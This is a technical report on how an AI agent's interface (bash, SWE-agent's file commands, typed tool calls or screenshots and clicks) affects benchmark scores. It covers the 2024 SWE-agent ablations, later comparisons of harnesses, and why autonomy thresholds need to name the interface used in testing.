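# Shell access, curated tools and graphical interfaces: how the interface changes an AI agent's measured ability

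## How an AI agent acts on a computer, and why a threshold must name the interface

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out on a computer, and the result goes back to the model as text or an image. People use agents to repair software, analyse data and operate desktop applications. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs an interface to act on a computer: a command line, a set of tools designed for it, or a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The interface affects how much work the agent gets done, so it also affects any measurement of the agent's ability and any rule that relies on that measurement.

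### The loop

One of the smallest working agents is mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines from Princeton and Stanford. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven agent programs, print its loop almost whole. It runs like this:

1. The program starts a list of messages with a standing instruction and the text of the task.
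2. It checks its limits on cost, number of steps and time.
3. It sends the whole list to the model and adds the model's reply to the list.
4. It takes the command out of the reply and runs it in bash, the usual Linux command line.
5. It adds whatever the command printed to the list and returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. During a run, the list is the model's only record of its earlier steps, and it grows with every step. A command's output therefore matters nearly as much as its effect, because a thousand irrelevant lines would stay in the list for the rest of the run. Small design choices also affect what the model has to write. In mini-SWE-agent, each command starts in a fresh shell, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command and the model must repeat it each time.

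### Model, harness and interface

The harness, which many researchers call the "scaffold", is all the software around the model. Barbaste and colleagues divide it into seven parts: the loop, the model connection, the tools, memory and context handling, safety controls, sub-agent coordination and extension mechanisms. The interface is the portion of the harness that determines which actions the model can take and the form in which it receives results. Most of the interface is in the tools, but some is in the context handling, because a harness that shortens old results changes what the model sees.

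Harnesses differ widely in how many tools they give a model. Mini-SWE-agent has one, bash. Pi, a deliberately sparse open-source harness, offers four by default. The source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic sells for use with its own Claude models, contains 43. Claude Code is a native harness, meaning one that comes from the model's own developer.

Harnesses differ in their settings as well as their tools. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares models across harnesses, the open-source harness OpenHands stops after 500 steps and keeps the full history, while Pi and Claude Code have no step limit and compress the history as it nears the model's context limit. A difference in score between OpenHands and Pi could come from the step limit or the handling of history.

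In this report, "harness" on its own means the software that turns a model into an agent. The field also uses the word for an evaluation harness, which sets up the task, records the run and checks the result (*Work Agents*, 2026).

### One edit through four interfaces

A small edit shows what an interface changes. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced a set of file commands built for language models, illustrates them with diophantine.py, a 3,093-line Python file. Line 404 reads `elif (total_degree > 3):` and needs a second condition. The real condition is long, so `same_power` stands in for it below.

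With a raw shell, meaning only bash, the model might begin with `grep -n "total_degree > 3" diophantine.py`, which prints every matching line with its number, including line 404. A second command, `sed -n '395,412p' diophantine.py`, prints the surrounding lines. The third, `sed -i '404s/> 3/> 3 and same_power/' diophantine.py`, makes the edit. It prints nothing, even if the pattern matched no text and the file is unchanged, so a careful agent runs a fourth command to print line 404 again. A model that is sure of the text can chain the search, edit and check into one action, or write a short program that does all three.

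With SWE-agent's commands, the job takes four actions. The model opens the file, runs `search_file "total_degree > 3"`, and uses `goto 404` to display a window of at most 100 numbered lines, with a count of the lines above and below it. It then writes `edit 404:404`, the new text and `end_of_edit`. As part of this last action, a program called a linter checks the change for mistakes such as a missing bracket. If the linter finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit and shows the model the error, along with the code before and after the edit. Otherwise, the window reappears with the new line in place.

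In a typed tool call, the model fills in named fields instead of composing a command line. The editor in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, part of the documentation for Claude, has four commands: view, replace, create and insert. To replace text, the model supplies the file path, the current text in `old_str` and the new text in `new_str`, with no line numbers. The software looks for an exact match, including spaces, and reports a replacement if it finds only one. If the text occurs three times, the software returns an error with the number of matches and a request for more context. If the text doesn't occur, it returns a different error.

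This editor has no search command, so an agent with no other tool must read the file, whole or in ranges, until it finds the line. A 3,093-line file would exceed the 10,000-character limit in Anthropic's sample configuration. Harnesses such as Claude Code add a typed search tool, which lets the agent do the job in three calls: search, view and replace.

Graphical computer use works through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* defines 17 actions, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type`, `key`, `scroll` and `zoom`, and the model gives every position as a pair of pixel coordinates. If the file is already open in a text editor, the model first requests a screenshot. It clicks in the text, presses Ctrl+F, types the search phrase, presses Return and requests another screenshot. It then zooms in to read the line, clicks just after the 3, types the extra condition,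 presses Ctrl+S and requests a last screenshot.

That is eleven actions, but they fit into four replies because the model can send several in one reply, and the harness runs them in order until one fails. A click or keystroke need only return "OK", which confirms that the action happened but not where it landed. The model has to read the next picture to find that out.

| Interface | Actions, if nothing goes wrong | How the model learns that the edit worked |
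|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4, or 1 when chained | It prints the line again |
| SWE-agent's commands | 4 | The linter passes and the window shows the new line |
| Typed tool calls | 3 with a search tool | A short success or error message |
| Screenshots and clicks | 11, in 4 replies | It reads a screenshot |

The granularity of an interface is the amount of work that one action does. A click is close to the finest possible. In a shell, one action can be a two-letter command or a two-hundred-line program, depending on what the model writes.

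### Reach and ease

An agent can add the new condition to line 404 through any of the four interfaces, but the interfaces differ in reach and ease. Reach is the range of actions an interface makes possible, and ease is how reliably, and with how little effort, a particular model can perform them.

SWE-agent sits on top of the Linux shell and leaves the ordinary commands available, so it differs from the raw shell only in ease. Typed tools can also differ in reach. An agent that has only the four editor commands can change a program but cannot run it, so it cannot test its own fix. It has less reach than an agent with a shell or SWE-agent, and its ease differs too. Pi's four tools are read, bash, edit and write. Because bash gives Pi the same reach as the shell, the two differ only in ease.

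Screenshots and clicks differ from the other three in both respects. An agent with a mouse can operate a drawing program that has no typed commands, whereas an agent with a shell could at best alter the program's files. The graphical agent can also run any shell command, though slowly, but only if the desktop gives it a terminal window. Under the instructions for Anthropic's first computer tool, from October 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the model had no access to a terminal. Many set-ups now combine interfaces. Anthropic's current example gives the model the screen, the typed editor and bash.

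Reach and ease affect test results differently. If the interface lacks the reach a task requires, the agent scores zero on that task, however able the model and however long it runs. If the interface has the reach but is hard to use, the agent takes extra steps and makes more mistakes, which a better model or a larger allowance of steps can make up for. Such an interface may therefore badly hamper one model but hardly slow its successor.

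### What a published score holds fixed

Two families of tests recur in the research on interfaces. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a copy of a project's code and a real bug report or request from the website GitHub, which the agent must resolve by editing the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the edited code must pass some hidden tests that the original code failed and continue to pass others that it already passed.

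SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks that costs less to run. SWE-bench's maintainers kept only problems whose reference solution edits a single file in at most three places, which favours self-contained bugs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and is meant to exclude flawed ones. In the original set, some tests rejected correct solutions and some descriptions left out what the tests required. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and removed any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious flaw.

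SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of coding agents, but OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed, 59.4% of which had material faults in their tests or descriptions. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the published solutions or task details from memory. The subset is still useful for comparing interfaces on one model, although a model that has memorised a solution needs little help from any interface.

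Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, from configuring servers to fitting scientific data. Each task consists of an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a set of automatic checks and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The first release, in May 2025, had 80 tasks, version 2.0 had 89 and version 3.0 had 74. Version 4.0 removed eight of those, leaving 66.

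A score on any such test is the share of tasks solved, and it depends on at least four things:

S(model, interface, task set, budget)

The budget is the amount of money, time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a run can use before it ends. A published score always depends on a particular model, interface, task and budget, even when only the model is named, because a model can't be tested without a way to act, a task and a stopping point. The announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0 shows how the interface can be left out. One chart lists a score of 33.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code, and another lists the same score for Fable 5 without naming the harness.

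Each of the other terms can move a score too:

- The task set changes under a constant name. When its developers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported, the result for Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. The research group behind Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page runs 484 of the 500 tasks, those that work on its own machines.
- Budgets range widely. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task and then submitted whatever edits existed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours.
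- An interface can change while its list of tools stays the same. SWE-bench gives every model bash alone in its standard comparison, yet warns that results from the first and second major versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable. The first picked the command out of the model's prose and the second receives it as a tool call. (A setting for randomness in the model's output changed as well.)

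The effect of an interface is then a difference in which only one term varies:

S(m, i₁, T, b) − S(m, i₂, T, b)

Here m is the model, i₁ and i₂ are two interfaces, T is the task set and b is the budget. The rest of the harness must also stay the same, or the difference will be due to the harness rather than the interface. Public rankings rarely meet this condition. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and Fable 5 scored 33.8% in Claude Code. Both the model and the harness differ, so separating their effects on the 0.6-point gap would require running each model in the other's harness.

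### The missing term in an autonomy threshold

An autonomy threshold is the measured level of task performance, without human help, at which a rule imposes duties, limits or a ban on an AI system. For example, a rule might require extra security once a system can complete half of a fixed set of day-long software jobs on its own. In the notation above, the duty begins when S reaches τ, here 50%.

Suppose a model solves 40% of those jobs through screenshots and clicks and 60% through a shell, with the same tasks and budget. Both measurements are correct, but only the second puts the model over the threshold. A rule based only on what the system "can do unaided" doesn't specify which measurement to use, so a developer who wanted to avoid the duty could choose to test with screenshots and clicks without falsifying anything.

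In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its measures for a "Model Autonomy" risk level, and reported in the same announcement that GPT-4 had scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, depending on the harness. The interface accounts for only part of that range, because the harnesses differed in other ways too, and the weakest simply retrieved some files and asked for a solution. But if the threshold had been 10% or 20%, whether GPT-4 reached it would have depended on the harness.

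The word "unaided" is also ambiguous about help that people set up in advance. No person helps SWE-agent while it runs, but an engineer decided beforehand that a linter should catch its broken edits. A threshold must specify whether the model's ability includes that linter before anyone can measure against it.

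## File viewers, search and edit commands: the 2024 SWE-agent experiment

SWE-agent's linter was one part of a larger experiment. In 2024 Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, both with a Linux shell alone and with commands added to it for viewing, searching and editing files. The model solved 11.0% of the tasks with the shell alone and 18.0% with the added commands. The team then changed or removed the components one at a time to see how much each mattered.

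Yang and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, called their design an "agent-computer interface", after the human-computer interfaces of ordinary software. The term covers the commands a model can use, the form in which results come back and the handling of old messages. They argued that a language model is a new kind of user. A person can skim a long printout and ignore most of it, but a model has to process all of it. Every word adds computation, and irrelevant text can make the model's work worse. Programmers designed the shell for people, so it might suit a model badly.

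The findings concern a model from November 2023 and are now dated. In its description of mini-SWE-agent on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the same team now says much of this tooling is "not needed at all" with more capable models. The experiment still matters because it tested the parts of an interface separately and reported a score for each.

### Budget and tuning

SWE-agent had a budget of $4 per task, enough for roughly 30 to 40 turns of one command each. Successful runs on the full SWE-bench used a median of 12 turns and $1.21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would have helped much.

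The team put more work into tuning SWE-agent than the shell agent. They read transcripts of SWE-agent's runs on a separate set of development tasks and changed the design where the model struggled. They then tried combinations of window size, history length and randomness on 37 of those tasks. With the other settings at their final values, SWE-agent solved 15.1% of them with a 100-line window and 10.8% with a 200-line window. The team also added tips to the prompt based on mistakes they had seen. Their paper describes no comparable tuning for the shell agent, which they adapted from an earlier project called InterCode. Some of the difference between 11.0% and 18.0% may therefore come from the extra tuning.

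### The components

The 100-line file viewer takes the place of `cat`, the shell command that prints a whole file. Besides `open` and `goto`, the model has two commands that scroll the window up and down. A shell can print part of a file too, but it keeps no position, so the model has to work out new line numbers each time it wants to read on. The viewer fails when the model doesn't know where to look and simply scrolls. Paging through the 3,093 lines of diophantine.py would take 31 windows, about as many turns as a whole run allowed, and the prompt told the model to jump with `goto` instead. (The paper prints the documentation for the two scroll commands with their directions swapped.)

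The model searches with `find_file` for file names, `search_file` for text within one file and `search_dir` for text across a folder. `search_dir` lists each matching file with its number of matches, but not the matching lines. Princeton NLP, the university's language research group, explains in its online documentation that showing more context around each match "proved to be too confusing for the model". If a search finds more than 50 results, the model sees only a suggestion to search for something more specific. This keeps the message list short, but the model must use another turn to search again.

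The edit command takes line numbers and new text, and can replace any number of lines at once. In a successful run on Requests, a Python library for web traffic, the agent replaced line 428 of a file with four new lines in a single action. An agent with only a shell would mainly do this by using `sed`, which is awkward for changes that span several lines, or by rewriting the entire file. Either way, it needs another command to see the result. SWE-agent's edit command goes wrong when the model gives the wrong line numbers or the wrong indentation, which is part of Python's syntax.

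The syntax checker catches some of those mistakes. After an edit to a Python file, the harness runs a standard linter, flake8, to check for eight kinds of error, including invalid syntax, bad indentation and names that the file never defines. If the edit is rejected, the model receives a message with the error, the proposed version and the original. The team tried leaving out parts of this message. Without the error, the model could misdiagnose its mistake. Without the proposed version, it repeated the same edit more often, and without the original, it sometimes worked from a faulty copy earlier in the message list.

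The linter also blocks some sensible edits. To remove a parameter from a function, a programmer might delete it from the function's first line and then from the lines that use it. The linter rejects the first step because the remaining lines now refer to an undefined name, so the agent has to work in the opposite order or make both changes at once. The linter also doesn't test whether an edit works. In a run on Django, a web framework, it rejected an edit that used two functions without importing them. The agent added the import, the harness accepted the edit, and the agent submitted it without running the code. The linter was also specific to Python, so researchers had to adapt the edit command to use a different one for the JavaScript tasks in *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024).

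Finally, the harness trims the history. It keeps the last five results in full and replaces each older one with a single line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". The model's own reasoning and commands stay. Trimming saves money and removes out-of-date copies of files, but if the model needs something it read ten turns ago, it has to open the file again. When a command prints nothing, the harness adds a message that the command ran successfully, because blank results had led the model to run needless commands.

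The agent could still use the shell, so removing one of the special commands made tasks harder but not impossible. It frequently ran Python to test its changes, and only programs that wait for a person to type, such as the editor Vim, did not work.

### Removing one component at a time

An experiment that removes or alters one part of a system to measure its effect is called an ablation. Yang and colleagues ran eight on SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4 Turbo:

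| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved | Out of 300 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% | 54 | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 31 | −7.7 |
| Edit command without syntax check | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | 36 | −6.0 |
| No search tool | 15.7% | 47 | −2.3 |
| 30-line window | 14.3% | 43 | −3.7 |
| Whole file instead of a window | 12.7% | 38 | −5.3 |
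| Full history | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 | −1.7 |

The edit command had the largest effect. Without it, the agent scored 10.3%, slightly below the 11.0% scored by an agent with only a shell. The viewer, the search commands and the trimmed history therefore brought no visible gain unless the model could also edit easily. Part of the reason is that the pieces depend on one another, since the edit command needs the line numbers that the viewer supplies. This also means that the losses from removing each piece separately can't be added to get their combined effect. The losses for the edit command, the search tool and the trimmed history total 13 points, almost twice the gap between SWE-agent and the shell-only agent.

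Removing the edit command also removes the syntax check, so the 7.7 points reflect the loss of both. In a comparison of the three editing versions, the command itself accounts for 4.7 points and the check for 3.0.

The agent did worse with one-by-one search than with no search tool, solving 12.0% of the tasks instead of 15.7%. The tool imitated the search function in editors such as Vim and VSCode. It displayed the first match with a few surrounding lines, and the commands `next` and `prev` moved between matches. A person who gets 40 matches will usually look at a few and then try a better search term, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to call `next` until it had seen every match. Each call used a turn and added more text to the message list, so a search with 40 matches could use up the entire $4 budget before the agent had changed any code.

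The agent without a search tool could still run `grep`, which prints all its matches in one turn, though the output could be long and messy. The agent with one-by-one search could also run `grep`, so the added tool didn't limit what it could do. One-by-one search did harm because the model used it even though it was inefficient.

### The 10.7-point figure

The introduction to the SWE-agent paper gives a gain of 10.7 percentage points over an agent with only the Linux shell. That comparison isn't like for like. It sets the complete SWE-agent, which had a demonstration in its prompt, against a shell agent that had none. A demonstration is a transcript of an agent solving a different task, and the model reads it before starting its own. Yang and colleagues tested both agents with and without one:

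| | Shell only | SWE-agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a demonstration | 11.0% | 18.0% | 7.0 |
| Without a demonstration | 7.3% | 16.3% | 9.0 |

The interface thus adds 7 points if both agents get a demonstration and 9 if neither does. The 7-point figure is the better estimate of what the commands added, since it compares each agent at its best. Yang and colleagues used the same comparison later in the paper, where they reported a relative increase of 64%, from 11.0 to 18.0.

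With the demonstration, the shell agent solved 11 more tasks and SWE-agent solved five more. Yang and colleagues thought it mainly taught the model to format its commands correctly, and were unsure whether it helped the model fix the bugs. The demonstration raises the same problem for an autonomy threshold as the linter does, because GPT-4 Turbo with a plain shell would have passed a 10% threshold only if it had a demonstration.

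Letting the model act in a loop mattered at least as much as giving it special commands. The model scored 2.7% with retrieved files and a single attempt. Acting through an ordinary shell raised its score to 11.0%, a gain of 8.3 points, and SWE-agent's commands added another 7.0 points.

### How much could be chance

Three hundred tasks make a fairly small sample, and a different 300 could have given a different gap. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the 7-point gap is

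√(0.18 × 0.82 / 300 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 300) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, is then 1.4 to 12.6 points. The real interval is probably somewhat narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks, but a precise figure would require knowing which tasks each one solved. SWE-agent's commands very likely helped GPT-4 Turbo. Whether they helped a little or a lot is much less certain.

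Yang and colleagues ran the complete SWE-agent six times on the 300 tasks and got scores between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the 18.0% was not a lucky result. However, the runs did not all solve the same tasks. On average, one run solved 17.9% of them, while at least one of two runs solved 23.9%. Two runs of the same agent therefore had different outcomes on about 12% of the tasks, or 36 of the 300. With that much variation, two equally good versions could easily differ by up to 4 points in a single comparison, although the six totals happened to be closer together than that.

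By this standard, the differences in five of the eight ablations are too small to trust: the demonstration (1.7 points), the search tool (2.3), the syntax check (3.0), the trimmed history (3.0) and the 30-line window (3.7). These components may well have helped, but 300 tasks are too few to establish it. The 5.3-point loss from showing whole files is borderline because it exceeds 4 points but not the 5.8 required by the formula above. The losses from one-by-one search and from removing the edit command exceed both thresholds, though the search loss does so narrowly.

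A separate problem is what counted as a solved task. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues examined SWE-agent's 54 successes on SWE-bench Lite by hand. In 18 of them, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. In another eight, the agent's fix was wrong or incomplete, but the tests were too weak to detect it. That leaves 28 sound solutions, which lowers the success rate from 18.0% to 9.3%. A second audit, UTBoost, independently found leaked solutions and weak tests on a large scale, according to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026).

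Aleithan and colleagues did not examine the shell agent's successes, so their audit cannot show whether the gap between the interfaces would shrink. It might not shrink much, because even when a bug report contains the answer, the agent still has to find the right file and make the edit, which SWE-agent's commands made easier. But the 18.0% score greatly overstated how well GPT-4 Turbo could repair software.

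### Recovering from a broken edit

In the ablation, the agent scored only 3.0 points higher with the syntax check, but the transcripts suggest that the gain was real. Yang and colleagues found that the linter rejected at least one edit in 1,185 of the 2,294 runs on the full SWE-bench (51.7%), and three or more in half of those runs. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which dropped to 57.2% after one rejection.

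On average, the agent had failed 2.2 times in a row when it recovered and 5.6 times when it gave up and did something else. Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort the unsolved runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause, and it attributed 23.4% of them to repeated edits that never succeeded. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own in 87% of a test sample of only 15 runs.

GPT-4 Turbo was evidently poor at recovering from its mistakes, and the check could help with this. Without it, a misplaced bracket stays in the file until the model next runs the program, by which time it may have made further edits that it also has to sort out. The check reports the mistake at once, so the model can try again on a file that still works.

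The recovery figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they all come from runs with the check switched on. A direct test would have to track broken edits in runs without the check. The drop from 90.5% to 57.2% also doesn't mean that a first mistake caused all the later ones, since difficult edits are more likely to fail on both the first and second attempts.

### The four design principles

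Yang and colleagues drew four principles from their work, with uneven support from the measurements:

1. **Actions should be simple.** A command should have few options and short documentation, whereas many shell commands have dozens of options. Yang and colleagues applied this to every SWE-agent command, but none of their ablations tested a complicated command against a simple one that did the same job. The principle rests on what they saw in transcripts and on the overall gap.
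2. **Actions should be compact.** An important operation, such as finding or changing a piece of code, should take as few turns as possible. This has the best evidence, because the two largest effects in the experiment came from removing the edit command and from making the model step through search results.
3. **Feedback should be informative but concise.** The model did worse with a 30-line window and with whole files than with 100 lines. The whole-file result is borderline and the 30-line result is within the range of chance. The message for commands that print nothing had no ablation of its own.
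4. **Guardrails should stop errors from spreading.** The evidence is the 3.0-point effect of the syntax check, too small to trust by itself, and the recovery figures, which make it plausible.

Current tools still follow the second principle, but the original commands have been replaced. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes current practice as a bash tool plus an editor that replaces an exact piece of text. The editor still makes a change in one action, but the model no longer has to give line numbers.

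Yang and colleagues designed their commands around GPT-4 Turbo, then tested them with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which solved 13.0% of SWE-bench Lite. They presented this as a sign that the interface carries over to other models. But they never ran Claude 3 Opus with the shell alone, so the result shows that it could use the commands, but not whether they improved its performance.

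## The raw shell with later models: why purpose-built commands stopped being needed

About a year after SWE-agent, the same Princeton and Stanford team released mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly all of the special commands and gives the model little more than a plain shell. On PyPI, the team describes the goal as an agent that is "100x simpler" and still works "nearly as well". By late 2026, several groups had compared harnesses this small with much larger ones and found little or no loss in performance for the strongest models.

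### How mini-SWE-agent works

Mini-SWE-agent runs each command as a separate process through `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function that starts a program, waits for it to end and collects its output. SWE-agent instead kept one shell session open for the whole run. Separate processes are less convenient for the model, but one command can't leave a broken session for the next. They also make the agent easy to isolate, because an engineer can run the commands inside a sealed container by replacing `subprocess.run` with `docker exec`.

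Mini-SWE-agent lacks SWE-agent's syntax check, so the model has to check its own edits. It also keeps the old results that SWE-agent trims from the history, so a researcher who reads the transcript sees exactly what the model saw.

The team's first published score for mini-SWE-agent, in 2025, was 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The program's PyPI page now lists a score of over 74%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro reaching 74%. The maintainers of SWE-bench say they don't tune the program to get higher scores, so most of the rise probably came from newer models.

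An agent that scores high with bash alone might still benefit from richer tools. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, but they warn that developers reported these figures themselves, for different models and at different dates. They think the larger systems mainly add safety controls, recovery, cost management and ways to extend the program.

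### The bash-only ranking

The main SWE-bench ranking is open to any system, including programs that make several attempts at a task and pick one, so a high place can be due to the model or to the software around it. The maintainers added a ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration, to allow an "apples-to-apples comparison".

Vals AI, a company that tests models, takes the same approach, giving each model a single bash tool so that the result depends on the model and not the harness. DeepSWE, a newer set of 113 programming problems in five languages, also uses mini-SWE-agent, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

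Testing every model in the same bash shell can still favor some models over others, because a model trained to work through other tools may do worse in bash than in its usual harness. How much this matters depends on how far a model's score moves when it switches harness.

### One model in several harnesses

Researchers at Shandong University ran five models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source harness) and mini-SWE-agent on nearly 500 programming tasks. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that the most elaborate and the most minimal harness were statistically equivalent within five percentage points. This is a stronger result than finding no significant difference, because it rules out a larger gap. The third harness did worse, and the cost per task varied by up to a factor of three for the same model.

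*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the tools. One of its harnesses has only bash and no standing instructions. Another adds a general prompt and dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. The comparison also includes Claude Code and Codex. On 100 tasks, the choice of harness changed the cost a good deal but the accuracy very little. With so few tasks, though, the comparison could easily miss a gap as large as the 7 points that SWE-agent's commands added to GPT-4 Turbo's score.

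Both studies used standalone tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) instead used 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request, and never learns whether its work passed the hidden tests. An attempt succeeds if the final code passes all of the chain's tests.

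In mini-SWE-agent, ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, and their scores ranged from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cuadron and Gupta then ran four models in Codex, OpenHands and Pi. None completed more chains there than in mini-SWE-agent, and they often completed fewer. They also failed at largely the same requests.

The reason seems to be that better tools don't address the main cause of failure. The agents stopped when their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake, then built on the faulty code in the next request. An editor or a search command doesn't reveal that kind of mistake. Outside information did help, and the average rose from 51% to 59% when Cuadron and Gupta told the agent each time a request failed verification and let it attempt one repair. Their harness comparison is therefore good evidence that extra tools don't make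 an agent check its work better, but weaker evidence about how much tools help with editing.

### Freehand

In these comparisons the small harness roughly tied with the large ones. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Freehand*, a study from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, report that theirs won. They argue that preset rules help weaker models but hold back stronger ones, and they built a harness that leaves almost every decision to the model. alokrm (2026), in *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained*, lists its four parts:

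- a prompt of about 200 words, which describes the set-up but prescribes no way of working
- a bash tool, with a time limit that the model chooses for each command
- a history file, which the model can edit to keep or drop what it likes
- a meter, which reports the size of the context, the cost and the time after every turn

The native harnesses have much more built in. Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed text and 23 tools, and it summarises the history when the context is 90% full. Claude Code starts with about 8,500 tokens of fixed text and 22 tools, roughly half the number in its source code.

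Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on five benchmarks that include terminal work, science and desktop tasks. Freehand beat the model's native harness in all 11 combinations tested, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* that the widest gap was on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% there with Freehand, at $3.96 per task, and 68.3% with Codex, at $14.94. Without this result, the average gain across the other ten combinations is still about 4.8 points.

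If the harnesses were equally good and each combination were an independent coin toss, 11 wins out of 11 would happen about once in 2,000 tries. The combinations share models and benchmarks, so they aren't independent, but the result is still hard to attribute to luck. A more serious concern is that the researchers designed one of the harnesses and may have put more effort into refining it, as the SWE-agent team did in 2024.

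The 5.1 points also don't measure the value of removing tools, because Freehand differs from Codex and Claude Code in its prompt, time limits and handling of history as well. Zeng and colleagues ran another harness that had only bash but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. Freehand beat that too, so at least some of its advantage must come from something other than having fewer tools.

Time limits on commands may be one feature of a harness that affects results. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on eight tasks, twice each, in two small harnesses. One had four tools, a set workflow and a 20-second limit on commands. The other, more minimal harness copied Freehand's approach. The agents passed every ordinary task in both, and the minimal harness cost 13 to 17% less to run. Alfred and Bob designed one task to expose the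 time limit, a software build that takes 35 seconds. Under the 20-second limit, the agents spent 8 to 10 turns on it and passed one of four runs. When they could choose their own limit, they finished in three turns and passed all four.

### Weaker models lose more

With lower-tier models, Freehand's advantage reverses and the native harnesses win by 5 to 7 points, according to alokrm. Alfred and Bob didn't find this reversal with Haiku 5.5, the smaller of their two models, but their tasks were probably too easy to show it.

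The finance-software company Ramp provided a broader test by running models in their native harnesses and in one with only bash. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the changes for 13 models with their scores on a general index of ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis. These are the three largest and three smallest losses:

| Model | Ability index | Native harness | Bash only | Change in points |
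|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two strongest models in the table either gained or lost almost nothing, while the weakest lost 9.8 points. Across all 13 models, the index accounts for about 30% of the variation in the change (R² = 0.304). The p-value is 0.051, so a trend at least this strong would turn up about one time in twenty if ability made no difference.

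Results for successive models from one developer support the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which uses a harder successor to SWE-bench, found that GPT models scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a harness that gives them a raw shell. The gap shrank from 25% for GPT-5 to 4% for the later GPT-5.4.

For very small models, the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Mingbird, which controls when the agent may treat a task as complete, scored best at every size. With a 1.9-billion-parameter model, Mingbird produced all the required files in 12 of 18 cases, while mini-SWE-agent did so in none. At the smallest size, the best harness scored 0.653 points higher than the worst, whereas keeping Mingbird and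 moving to a model six times as large added only 0.304 points.

Taken together, the results support a rough rule that built-in help matters less as models improve. Several cases don't fit it well.

GPT-6.1 Terra is the clearest example. Its ability index is almost the same as Muse Wonder's, but with bash alone it lost 9.8 points, while Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Terra was not weak at this particular work, since it scored higher than Opus 5.5 in its native harness. With bash alone it scored more than ten points lower than Opus 5.5, so a bash-only ranking would reverse their order. Terra would reach a 65% threshold only in its native harness.

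GPT-6 Luna also fits the rule poorly. In 2026 it lost more points without its native harness than the much older GPT-4 Turbo lost without SWE-agent's commands in 2024. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, since a native harness contains far more than a few file commands, and the tasks differ. Still, the need for help hasn't simply faded with each new generation. It may depend on how hard the tasks are for the model, or on how much the developer trained the model in the developer's own harness.

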